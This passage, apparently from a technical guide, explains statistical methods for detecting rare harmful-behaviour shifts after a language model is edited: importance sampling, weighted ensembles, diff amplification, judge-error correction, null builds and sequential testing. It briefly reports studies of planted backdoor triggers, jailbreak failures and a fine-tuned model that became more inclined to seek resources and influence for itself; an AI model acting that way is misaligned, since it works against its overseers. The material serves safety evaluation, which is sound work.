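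Counting the requests that get at least one harmful reply in 10,000 magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests will appear to get a harmful reply, even from a model that never writes one. This judge was probably more accurate, because only 17.9% of the requests got a harmful label with Olmo-3-7B. If the judge errs equally often on every request, it mislabelled at most about two in 100,000 of that model's replies. Most of Llama's 74% is therefore probably real, unless Llama's style makes the judge mislabel its replies more often.

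### What plain sampling costs

Suppose that, on one request, the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the edited model three times in 10,000 (assumed rates). The two sets of replies are independent, so their variances add. With rates p₁ and p₂, 80% power takes

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.85 × 0.0004 / 0.0002² = 78,500

replies from each model. About 8 of the original's replies and 24 of the edited model's would be harmful. With 10,000 replies from each, an exact test would detect the tripling less than 4% of the time.

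Checking all 313 requests separately with this many replies each would take 49 million replies in total. If every request had the same two rates, the tester could pool the requests and collect only about 250 replies per request from each model. But rates usually differ widely between requests. A single request with a harmful rate of 5% would contribute more to the average than the other 312 combined if each had a rate of 1 in 10,000, so a pooled comparison could mostly reflect that one request.

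### Sampling replies from a different model

Importance sampling, used above to choose prompts, can also produce replies. The tester samples from a proposal, R, which is a variant of the model in which the behaviour is more common. Each harmful reply then counts in proportion to how likely the real model was to write it. With h equal to 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate for the original is

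(1/k) × Σ [P(yᵢ) / R(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_k are the sampled replies.

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the proposal produces harmful replies 20% of the time, making each of them 2,000 times as likely. Each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0005. A sample of 1,000 replies contains about 200 harmful ones, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is 6.3% of its value. Plain sampling would need 2.5 million replies for the same precision.

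Real proposals save far less, because they don't raise the probability of every harmful reply by the same factor. A reply's weight is a product over its tokens, so small mismatches multiply. If the proposal gives each token of a 500-token reply 1% less probability than the original does, the reply's weight is 152 times what it would be with a perfect match.

#### Harmful replies that the proposal misses

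As with prompts, the estimate is right on average if the proposal can write every harmful reply that the real model can. But a tester who meets this condition can still get a misleading estimate. For example, half of the harmful probability might come from replies of kind A and half from kind B, while the proposal writes A 20% of the time but B only once in a million replies, which is less often than the real model does.

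In 99.9% of samples of 1,000 replies, B never appears, and the estimate is about 0.5 in 10,000, half the true rate, with a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.56. In the remaining samples, one reply of kind B has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to 5%, which is 500 times too high. As with the large weights on prompts, only the average over many samples is correct, and here the narrow interval also makes the typical estimate look precise.

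The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem here, because all the harmful replies in the typical sample have the same weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains that the replies the proposal hardly ever generates can contribute most to the variance, so the worst mismatches are the least likely to show up in a sample from the proposal.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tuned two methods of this type to find toxic stories from a small model, then reused the samples after widening the definition of "toxic". The true rate under the widest definition was about 2.9 in 10,000. The reused samples gave estimates of 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000, around 60% too low, because the proposals had concentrated on stories that met the old definition.

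A judge's false positives can also make the estimate too high. In the 20% example, an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge labels one refusal among the 1,000 replies as harmful, the estimate rises by 0.00125, more than 12 times the true rate. A person should therefore read every reply that has both a harmful label and a large weight.

### How far the saving has held up

Importance sampling reportedly needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* compared importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 weighted replies with plain-sampling estimates from 10,000, and the two agreed closely for most requests. The paper also tested sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest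 for the rarest behaviours.

These checks are weakest for very rare replies. One harmful reply in 10,000 is the lowest rate above zero that brute force can measure with 10,000 replies, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests for which brute force found no harmful replies. If a request's true rate is 1 in 10,000, this happens 37% of the time, and the brute-force estimates that remain average 1.6 in 10,000. A perfect estimator would then look too low, so the comparison can't be used to tell whether the method misses some harmful replies at these rates. The paper also lists some estimates below one in a billion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

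*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* avoids this difficulty by testing on events whose probability is easier to calculate, such as whether a particular token appears in a reply. At each position of an ordinary reply, the model assigns that token a probability, whether or not the token comes up. Adding these probabilities and stopping once the token has appeared gives an estimate that is right on average. For the rarest events tested on the small model GPT-2, this gave reference values with a standard error of 0.74%. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, counting occurrences would take about 100 billion replies to reach a standard error of even 10%.

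A tester can use the same calculation directly if a single token identifies the unwanted behaviour. Most kinds of harm have no such token, but the paper's results show how much a good proposal might help in those cases. For events rarer than one in ten million, its importance sampling was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the proposal. However, with 128 replies per estimate on GPT-2, about 5% of estimates, averaged over events, were wrong by a factor of 16 or more.

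Even an accurate rate for one wording of a request may not predict the rate for another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to get round refusals. For one request, rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful replies from 0.02% to 45%. Plain sampling confirmed the general effect. When Llama-3.1-8B replied 100 times to each wording, at least one reply was harmful for 11% of 100 original requests and 61% of their worst rewordings. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually measure several wordings roughly before measuring one precisely.

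### Moving effort within a reply

Liu and colleagues adapted weighted ensemble sampling from molecular simulation. The method needs no proposal distribution. It resembles the staged method of Eshra and colleagues, but its stages are successive parts of a reply.

Suppose the tester starts 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses after 20 tokens. Ten of the openings look likely to lead to harm. Their combined weight is 0.01, so the tester copies them until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.00002. The tester cuts the other 990 to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. The real model then continues all 1,000 openings. If 2% of the promising openings lead to harm and none of the others do, about ten replies are harmful, compared with an average of 0.2 without the copying. The weights of the ten harmful replies add up to 0.0002, which is the correct rate.

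The estimate is right on average no matter how badly the tester picks the promising openings, but a bad choice makes it noisier. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of picking openings, using a story prompt that led to toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000.

| Method | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best choice shown | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 0.38 |
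| Weighted ensemble, random choice | 0.18 |
| Importance sampling (two methods) | 0.47 and 0.62 |

The last row is calculated from the standard deviations they report. Only the best choices, which grouped openings by the model's internal activations before switching to the toxicity score, beat plain sampling. They also rank the methods by how close each method's average estimate came to a reference value, but that value is based on only 13 toxic stories in about a million and has a standard error of 28%, so it can't distinguish an error of 1% from one of 10%.

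On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble came closer to the reference rates than importance sampling did. The comparison is unfair to importance sampling because, on a request with a true harmful rate of 2.59%, its proposal failed to make harmful replies more common, producing them only 2.34% of the time. Judging by the spread over five runs, the weighted ensemble was no more efficient than plain sampling on the two requests with harmful rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, but perhaps five times as efficient on one with a rate of 0.25%.

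It has a clearer advantage when definitions change. The replies all come from the real model, so the tester can relabel them and reuse the weights. After the definition of "toxic" changed, the best weighted ensembles gave estimates within 2% of the reference rate.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A tester who can estimate how often each prompt produces a harmful reply can use the highest rates to estimate what would happen with many more prompts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025) describes a power law relating the number of prompts to the logarithm of the highest rate among them.

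Suppose the highest rate is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts (invented figures). The number of zeros in the denominator has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the highest rate will be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

Anthropic tested forecasts that extrapolated from, for example, 900 prompts to 90,000. For requests for dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will probably appear after release, but comparing forecasts with errors this large from before and after an edit could not reveal that the edit had tripled a rate. The full paper, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), notes that the forecasts have no uncertainty estimates and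 that the method does not check whether the tested prompts reach far enough into the tail for the fit to hold. The method also relies on future prompts resembling past ones and, like every other measure, can't detect a change in a group of prompts that the sample missed.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

The methods described so far estimate how often a predefined behaviour occurs. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Goodfire, 2025) describes a way to find behaviours that nobody has thought to define. At each token, the tester takes the edited model's scores, adds a multiple, a, of their difference from the original model's scores, and samples the next token from the result. This makes a token's probability proportional to Q × (Q/P)^a, where P and Q are its probabilities under the original and edited models. If an edit has raised a token's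 probability from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, setting a to 5 raises it to about 7%.

Goodfire fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated question about a marriage, about one reply in 10,000 was harmful, and amplification raised this to one in 30. Amplification also helped with a model that had a planted phrase tied to a hidden trigger. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one reply in 5,000, or one in 50 with amplification. A tester would learn what the planted behaviour was, but not what triggers it. This worked because the phrase already appeared occasionally without its trigger, and a better-hidden behaviour might not.

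The amplified frequency does not measure how often either model shows the behaviour. In Goodfire's third test, after 5% of a training run, a small model still refused a particular request in all 50,000 replies, so its true rate of compliance was probably below 6 in 100,000. The amplified version complied once in 25 replies, while even the fully trained model complied only once in 100. Amplification correctly indicated the direction in which training would change the behaviour, but greatly exaggerated how much it had changed so far.

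A tester should therefore treat an amplified reply as a lead to investigate. The tester can easily look up the edited model's own probability for that reply, then use weighted or plain sampling to estimate how common the behaviour is. Running the null build through the same procedure shows which oddities appear after any small change. The multiple has to be chosen carefully, because a large one makes the text incoherent. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical advice and 20 for the training run, where the difference between the models was much smaller. Amplifying towards the edited model makes behaviours it has lost rarer, so finding those requires swapping the two models.

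### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

A developer choosing between these estimators needs test cases with known rates and a way to score the errors. Relative squared error is a common choice, but it works badly for rare events. An estimate ten times too high scores 81, while no underestimate can score more than 1, so a method that always estimates zero looks far better than one that is sometimes ten times too high. Error on a logarithmic scale is the same for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low, but it is infinite when an estimate is zero.

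Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite and lets the developer choose how to weigh the two directions. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−a) dt,

multiplied by a power of q so that the same relative error costs about the same at every rarity. The small number ε keeps the score finite at zero. The exponent a sets the balance. At 1.5 the two directions count about equally, and higher values penalise underestimates more. The next table gives worked values with ε set to a thousandth of the true rate.

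| Estimate | Relative squared error | Score with a = 1.5 | Score with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 81 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 0.81 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Zero | 1 | 59 | 993 |

For any exponent, reporting a method's actual estimate gives the best expected score, so inflating the figures to look cautious does not improve it.

The choice of exponent can change which estimator scores best. Parulekar and Liu tested several estimators on small transformers, with target probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, their own method did as well as or better than one that tends to overestimate, but the other method did better when underestimates were penalised more. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often returned zero for the rarest targets. Developers should therefore choose the score before comparing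 estimators, and report zero estimates separately.

An average score can still hide rare, large errors, such as the one sample in 1,000 that came out 500 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* instead reports the error, in powers of ten, that 95% of repeated runs stay within. This figure is more stable with a limited number of runs, but it ignores the worst 5%, so it is worth having the average score as well. In the example with kinds A and B, nearly every run is too low by a factor of two, so the 95% figure would be about 0.3 and would miss the 500-fold error.

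### Estimating a difference instead of a rate

A screen compares two estimated rates, so errors in both affect its ability to detect a change. Suppose the rates are 1 and 3 in 10,000, and each estimate has a standard error of 30% of its value. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3² + 0.9²), or 0.95 in 10,000, so the test would detect the tripling only 56% of the time. A rise from 1 to 1.2 in 10,000 is much harder to detect. For 80% power, each estimate would need a standard error of about 4.6% of its value.

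Using the same replies for both models can remove much of this error. The tester draws one set of replies from a proposal R and weights each harmful reply by P/R for the original model and by Q/R for the edited one. If the edit makes every harmful reply 1.2 times as likely, the ratio of the two estimates is 1.2 whichever harmful replies the sample contains.

However, a proposal built from the original model may miss behaviours that the edited model has learned. Suppose both models write harmful replies of kind A once in 10,000 times, and the edit adds a new kind, B, at 2 in 10,000. If the proposal writes A often and B almost never, the estimated rate of harmful replies will be 1 in 10,000 for both models, and the tester will confidently report no change. KL estimates based on the original model's replies are poor at detecting new behaviours for the same reason. The weights Q/R should average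 1 over all replies, but checking this won't reveal the problem, because the missing B replies lower the average only to 0.9998.

A safer design builds one proposal from each model, draws half of the replies from each proposal, and divides by the average of the two proposals' probabilities. No weight can then be more than twice what the better proposal alone would have given. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) similarly combine several samplers, pushing each towards the rare event to a different degree. They tested this on a small story model, looking for text unusually hard to read. Combining samplers helps only if each kind of harmful reply is reached by at least one of them. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the method never found events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

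The tester can also look for gaps in the proposal using replies from other sources. If amplification turns up a reply of kind B, comparing its probability under the edited model and under the proposal immediately shows that its weight would be enormous. Plain sampling from the edited model is slower, since it takes about 15,000 replies to have a 95% chance of including one of kind B.

All the weighted comparisons need token probabilities from both models, and usually the model weights too, to build the proposals. An outsider who sees only text has to use plain sampling, which needs 78,500 replies per model to detect the tripling above.

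## Calibrating, stopping and reporting a screen

The tester should make most of the decisions in a screen before the edited model answers any prompts. Someone who has already seen the replies can easily pick the prompt group, tolerance or stopping point that gives the answer they hoped for, without meaning to. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Name the smallest shift that would matter.
2. Choose the prompt groups and count the tests.
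3. Run null builds on the same prompts, and check the judge against human labels.
4. Set one threshold for an alarm and another for a pass.
5. Fix the number of prompts, and decide whether anyone may look at the results early.
6. Run the edited model.
7. Repeat any alarm on new prompts.
8. Report the result, along with the shifts that the screen would probably have missed.

### How small a shift matters

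Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day. An edit that lowers the refusal rate on them by one percentage point would produce about 100 more harmful replies a day. A developer who would withdraw a build over that increase needs to detect a one-point shift, which takes about 7,850 harmful prompts at 10% churn. Many developers can't collect that many and have to settle for detecting a larger shift.

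Kaya chose a margin of five points in advance. Kaplan (2026) used the same figure as a reference point in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, but did not formally fix it before measuring. In the example above, five points would mean 500 more harmful replies a day. The figure probably reflects what a few hundred prompts can measure more than any judgement that a smaller shift is harmless.

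### Prompt groups and the number of tests

Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured how their behaviour changed on unrelated questions. In a preliminary run that measured seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although the model had become more inclined to seek resources and influence for itself. A tester therefore needs separate results for each behaviour or risk that matters.

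The settings a model runs under can matter as much as the prompts. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. Kaplan trained one copy on medical answers, three-quarters of them harmful, and another only on correct answers. On questions about self-interest, the first copy's share of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower than the second's with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and 30.4 points lower with reasoning off. The size of this gap may be specific to one small model, but if operators can switch reasoning off, a screen should test both settings.

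Each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm. Six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one. The simplest remedy, also used in the two-stage screen, is to divide the permitted 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With six tests, each is run at the 0.83% level, so a shift has to be 2.64 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The 7.85 in the sample-size formula becomes 12.1, so every group needs 54% more prompts. With 20 tests the increase is 90%, and with 100 it is 138%.

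Kaya used Holm's method, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest of six p-values with 5%/6, the next smallest with 5%/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The chance of any false alarm is still at most 5%, and the method detects every change that Bonferroni's would.

Dividing the prompt budget among groups usually weakens detection more than the correction does. With six equal groups, each gets a sixth of the prompts, so the tester should include a group only if there is reason to expect a shift there or a shift there would be especially harmful.

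Rewordings of the same request are not independent prompts. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two behaviours, made six paraphrases of each question, and calculated the errors using the 30 questions as units, not the 180 paraphrases. Suppose a tester makes 600 prompts by writing six paraphrases of each of 100 requests, and the changes on two paraphrases of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The 600 prompts are then equivalent to 600/(1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 171, independent prompts. The smallest detectable shift is almost twice as large as it would be with 600 separate requests.

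### Choosing null builds

The right null build depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Null build |
|---|---|
| Has anything changed? | The original, run again with the same settings |
| Is a 4-bit build worse than the 8-bit build already in use? | The 8-bit build |
| Did the content of the new training data do harm? | The original, given the same amount of training on unobjectionable data |
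| Did this training run turn out unusually? | The same training with a different random seed |

The null build has to use the same decoding as the edited model. With greedy decoding, rerunning Kaya's original models changed nothing. With random sampling, two runs of the same original model got different labels on 15.1% of the forced-start prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. The original and the 4-bit build got different labels on 18.1% and 19.4% respectively, so most of those differences came from sampling.

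A null build that helps to find the cause of a shift may be the wrong standard for accepting a model. Kaplan's original Qwen refused 87.1% of harmful requests with reasoning on. After training on correct medical advice it refused 78.6%, and after training on harmful advice 62.3%. Compared with the null build, the harmful data cost 16.3 points, but users of the harmful copy would experience the full drop of 24.8 points. (There were only 35 requests, so the difference between the original and the null build is within the noise.)

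For a retrained model, how much the null build differs from the original depends on which part of the training it repeats. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 pretrained models of one billion parameters and gave two copies of each the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They then measured how often each copy failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. These rates had an average correlation of 0.984 between two copies of the same pretrained model, but 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Repeating only the safety training therefore underestimates how much a new pretraining run would change these rates, but few developers can afford to repeat pretraining.

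In the same study, the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model broke another model, pretrained separately on the same data, about 7% less often. A developer who tests a newly pretrained model on jailbreaks collected from its predecessor may therefore see a small improvement even if the new model is no safer.

#### Why one null build may mislead

A null build is one draw from the many harmless changes the tester could have made. In Kaya's free-start test, three builds with shuffled rounding errors moved Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points. The 4-bit build's shift of −10.3 points looks very large next to the second of these but only somewhat large next to the first. Even an 8-bit build can look suspicious. Kaya's 8-bit llama.cpp build complied with jailbreaks 2.8 points less often than its original, a difference that was significant until Kaya corrected for four tests.

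If the edited model is another draw from the same set of harmless changes, the chance that it shifts further than all k null builds is 1/(k + 1). That chance is 50% with one null build and falls to 5% with 19. A tester with fewer than 19 can instead assume that the shifts follow a normal distribution. For Kaya's six random disturbances, this assumption gives a 95% range of about −15 to +13 points for a seventh, which includes the 4-bit build's shift. Six null builds are evidently too few to call a ten-point shift abnormal when the null builds vary this much, although the 4-bit build's shift is real and users would notice it.

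Post-training runs vary too. Chang and colleagues attribute 19% of the variance in their models' failure rates to the order of the safety-training examples. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.984, because two models can fail on the same prompts but at different overall rates.

Even when running many null builds is impractical, two or three are worth running. They are too few to set an exact threshold, but they will usually reveal a mistake in the set-up and give a rough idea of how much churn to expect.

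### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

Let q₁ be the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and q₀ the share of other replies that it correctly labels as something else. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship:

judged rate = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true rate + (1 − q₀).

If the judge is equally accurate on both models, the last term cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other, and the judged shift is (q₁ + q₀ − 1) times the true shift. For example, if the judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of reply, a true shift of one percentage point produces a judged shift of 0.8 points.

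The judge's mistakes can also add churn. Suppose it errs independently on 10% of replies. Two replies that deserve the same label then get different ones 18% of the time, while two that deserve different labels get different ones only 82% of the time, so a visible-change probability (d) of 1 falls to 0.82. If the true churn is 2%, the judged churn is about 19%. Detecting a true shift of one point would take about 1,570 prompts with a perfect judge and about 23,600 with this one.

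That is close to the worst case, because a judge often makes the same mistake on two similar replies, which leaves the label unchanged and adds no churn. Shared mistakes can still hide a shift, though. For example, a judge that labels every reply opening with "I'm sorry" as a refusal will miss an edited model that apologises and then complies.

Having the judge label the same replies twice measures only its random errors. Kaplan's judge gave 98.5% of replies the same label on a second pass and accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, so Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. But a judge that always makes the same mistake will give the same labels on both passes, so the tester also needs human labels. If the judge is right about 90% of the time, human labels for about 140 real refusals and 140 other replies will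 measure its accuracy on each group to within five percentage points. The sample should include replies from both models, because an edit can change the wording the judge relies on.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such labels to correct a judged rate. For a shift, the correction divides by q₁ + q₀ − 1. Kaya's figures for Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start test allow a rough check. The judge's harmful labels were right 86% to 92% of the time, but it found far less harm than the human labels did. These figures imply that it caught about half of the harmful replies (q₁) and wrongly flagged 3% to 5% of the others (1 − q₀). Correcting its shift of 6.2 points with these rates gives 13 to 15 points, much closer to the 19.4 points from the human labels. The correction does not make a shift easier to detect, because it enlarges the standard error by the same factor.

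The judge can also change between two screens if it is a model behind someone else's API. The safest course is to judge both models' replies again in the same session. For services that monitor a model continuously, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a check in which the judge regularly scores a fixed set of human-labelled items. Changes to the monitored model cannot affect those items, so if the judge's scores on them change, the judge has changed. In Li's experiments, this check identified a real change of judge version in all 60 runs.

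### A plan with 6,000 pairs

Suppose a tester can run 6,000 pairs, where a pair is one reply from each model to the same prompt. They draw 3,000 prompts from ordinary traffic and 600 for each of five risk groups, such as jailbreaks, weapons, self-harm, medical advice and requests in Portuguese. They assume 2% churn in traffic and 10% in the risk groups, and correct for six tests.

| Sample | Pairs | Upper limit on visible change if no labels differ | Net shift detectable with 80% power |
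|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 3,000 | 0.16% | 0.9 points, at 2% churn |
| Each risk group | 600 | 0.80% | 4.5 points, at 10% churn |

The third column extends the rule of three. With six samples, each limit may be wrong only 0.83% of the time, and ln(0.0083) is about −4.8, so the limit is about 4.8/n instead of 3/n. The limit applies to changes that the judge can detect. If a judge detects only half of the changed replies, up to 0.32% of traffic prompts could be affected.

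For the last column, the shift has to be 2.64 + 0.84 = 3.48 standard errors from zero. That is 4.5 points in a risk group (3.48 × √(0.10/600)) and 0.9 points in traffic (3.48 × √(0.02/3,000)).

#### Alarm, pass or neither

At these rates of churn, each of the six samples should produce about 60 changed labels. The exact McNemar test raises the alarm if at least 41 of the 60 change in the same direction. A 41-to-19 split corresponds to a measured shift of 3.7 points in a risk group or 0.73 points in traffic.

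A sample passes only if its 90% interval for the shift lies entirely within the largest acceptable shift. Suppose that limit is five points in a risk group and one point in traffic. With 60 changed labels, a sample then passes if the split is no more uneven than 38 to 22. Splits of 39 to 21 and 40 to 20 are inconclusive because they raise no alarm but don't pass, so the tester needs more prompts.

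If a build has to pass all six tests, a pass needs no correction for multiple testing. If one group has really shifted by more than its margin, the build can pass only if that group's test gives a false pass, which happens at most 5% of the time. An edited model with no net shift in any group would pass all six about 85% of the time.

#### What the plan gives up

If the tester used all 6,000 pairs on traffic and ran a single test, they could detect a shift of 0.5 points there instead of 0.9. Testing the risk groups as well gives up that precision but lets the tester detect shifts within those groups that would hardly move the overall rate.

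The plan would easily detect a shift as large as the one in Kaya's 4-bit Llama, but it would almost always miss a small one in traffic. If refusals fell by a net 0.1 points, the traffic test would raise an alarm only about 1% of the time. The two-stage method described earlier, which resamples the prompts whose results differ, could still detect such a change if it were large on the few prompts affected.

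Running one null build on the same prompts adds 6,000 replies to the 12,000 in the plan. The tester should also set aside new prompts for each group at the start, so that any repeat test uses prompts from the same source.

### Looking at the results early

Testing the results at five equally spaced points, each time at the 5% level, gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Testing more often makes that chance much higher. In Li's experiments, an ordinary test rerun after every new observation raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

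Richter and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called testing by betting. In a simple version for refusals, the tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Each time a prompt's label changes, the tester bets half the current wealth that the change is a lost refusal. The wealth grows by half if it is, and falls by half if the change is a new refusal. If the labels match, the wealth stays the same. The tester raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20.

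When lost and new refusals are equally likely, the bet is fair, so the average wealth stays at 1. Wealth ever reaches 20 in at most 5% of such tests. If it did so in more, the tester could stop each of those tests at that moment, and the average wealth would exceed 5% of 20, which is 1. This is Ville's inequality. It holds however often the tester looks, and for any permitted false-alarm rate α if the alarm is set at a wealth of 1/α.

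If three in four changed labels are lost refusals, this bet raises the alarm after about 24 changes on average, about as many as a one-sided test with a fixed sample size needs for 80% power. If fewer than about 63% are lost refusals, the wealth tends to shrink even when refusals are falling overall, so the bet suits only strongly uneven splits.

The full method chooses its bets by learning. A scoring function gives each reply a number from 0 to 1, such as its toxicity. Let b be the original's score on a prompt and b′ the edited model's. A small neural network, φ, trained only on the earlier prompts, tries to tell the two models' scores apart. The betting score for the new prompt is

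[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε,

and the tester multiplies the wealth by it. The network's output always lies between −q and q, where q is less than one half, so the wealth can't become negative. The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference that the tester is willing to accept. If ε is zero and the scores have the same distribution under both models, the betting score averages 1, as in the simple version.

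#### What the experiments showed

In tests on three chat models, Richter and colleagues caught almost 80% of even the mildest cases of removed safety training, and larger changes took fewer samples to detect. In a translation test, their method distinguished Llama 3 from a model trained for many languages in nearly all of 32 runs, after only 100 samples. They therefore claim that hundreds of prompts can be enough.

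When both sets of replies came from the same model, the betting test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Each rate comes from only 24 runs, so the proof is better evidence than the experiment. The small number of runs also limits the comparison with an ordinary test repeated after every batch. For two of the three models, the ordinary test raised false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%), while the betting test raised at most one (4.2%) for any model.

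All of these were broad shifts. The toxicity test used prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and the edits changed scores generally. In one experiment by Richter and colleagues, average toxicity ranged from about 0.07 to 0.11 among the Llama variants. They say the test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, so its detection rates are of little use for judging how well it would detect a change on one prompt in 1,000.

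#### What a tolerance lets through

The tolerance applies to a distance between the two models' scores, which is the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. Suppose an edit changes behaviour on a share π of prompts and leaves the rest alone. The unaffected prompts add nothing to this average. On an affected prompt, φ(b) − φ(b′) can be at most 2q, which is less than 1. Therefore

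distance ≤ 2qπ < π.

A tolerance of 0.01 permits a complete reversal on 1% of prompts. Even if the original model always refused those prompts and the edited model always complied, the test would have at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. Using more prompts would not help, because over 100 prompts the tolerance divides the wealth by about 2.7, while the one affected prompt among them can at most double it.

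Richter and colleagues used tolerances from 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings, to 0.076, its distance from a version trained to refuse less. The first allows behaviour to reverse on 0.38% of prompts and the second on 7.6%. Even with a tolerance of zero, the test can miss changes because it compares the overall distributions of scores, which stay the same if an edit removes refusals from some prompts and adds equally many elsewhere.

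The remedy is to run a separate test in each risk group, because a rare change affects a larger share of the prompts in its own group than in the whole set. Li simulated a drop in quality confined to one topic. Separate tests for each topic detected it, but a test that pooled all topics never did. With six tests, the tester sets the alarm at a wealth of 6/0.05, or 120, instead of 20. In the simple bet with a three-to-one split, reaching 120 takes about 60% more changed labels than reaching 20.

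Testing by betting makes it safe to stop a screen early once it raises an alarm, but a screen stopped early without an alarm is little evidence that the model hasn't changed. Kaya added the 4-bit build's rounding error to an uncompressed copy of Qwen2.5-3B, which should have reproduced the build's shift. On the first 150 prompts, the copy shifted by 0.7 points and the build by 4.7. On all 562 prompts, the copy shifted by 4.8 points and the build by 6.2. Someone who stopped after 150 prompts could have concluded that the copy had no shift.

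For a single release decision, a fixed number of prompts is simpler and gives a clear margin for a pass. Betting is better suited to monitoring a model that someone else may change at any time.

### Confirming an alarm

An alarm should lead to a second test on new prompts from the same group. The tester should plan for a smaller shift than the first test showed. Kaplan chose self-interest for further study because a preliminary run had shown a drop of about 18 points there. With newly written questions, the drop was 12 points. Kaya's free-start shifts also shrank on new prompts.

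Suppose a risk group shows a five-point fall in refusals and the tester wants to confirm a fall of at least three points. The tester now knows the direction in advance and is running only one test, so the one-sided formula applies. At 10% churn, it gives 6.18 × 0.10/0.03², or about 690 prompts.

Meanwhile, a person should read both models' replies to each prompt whose label changed, without knowing which model wrote which. For 60 changed labels, reading the 120 replies takes a few hours at most. It may show that the judge mislabelled a new style of refusal, or that most of the lost refusals concern one topic, which should then have its own group.

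If the second test finds nothing, the report should still include both results. The first may have been a false alarm, or the second may have missed a real shift. The new prompts give the best estimate of the shift's size, because the first result was selected for being large.

### What to report

A result without an alarm needs a statement of what the screen could have missed. For the 6,000-pair plan, it might read:

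> We compared the edited model with the original on 3,000 prompts from ordinary traffic and 600 in each of five risk groups, and found no significant change in refusals after correcting for six tests. At the churn we measured (2% in traffic and 10% in each risk group), the screen had less than an 80% chance of detecting a net shift smaller than 0.9 percentage points in traffic or 4.5 points in a risk group. We did not test other contexts.

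The tester must calculate the figures from the churn they measured, not the churn they planned for. If the measured churn was 15% in the jailbreak group, the detectable shift there is 5.5 points.

For each group, the report should also give the number of labels that changed in each direction and the interval for the net shift. A reader can calculate almost everything else from these. The report should name the null builds, give their results in the same form, and state the judge's accuracy against human labels for each model. It should also list the settings, including the sampling temperature, the maximum reply length, the system prompt and whether reasoning was on.

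Finally, the report should list any changes to the plan. Kaya names the tests that were planned but not reported and marks the comparisons added later as exploratory. Without such a list, a reader can't tell whether six reported tests were the only ones run or the best six of 20.

### Failures that look like results

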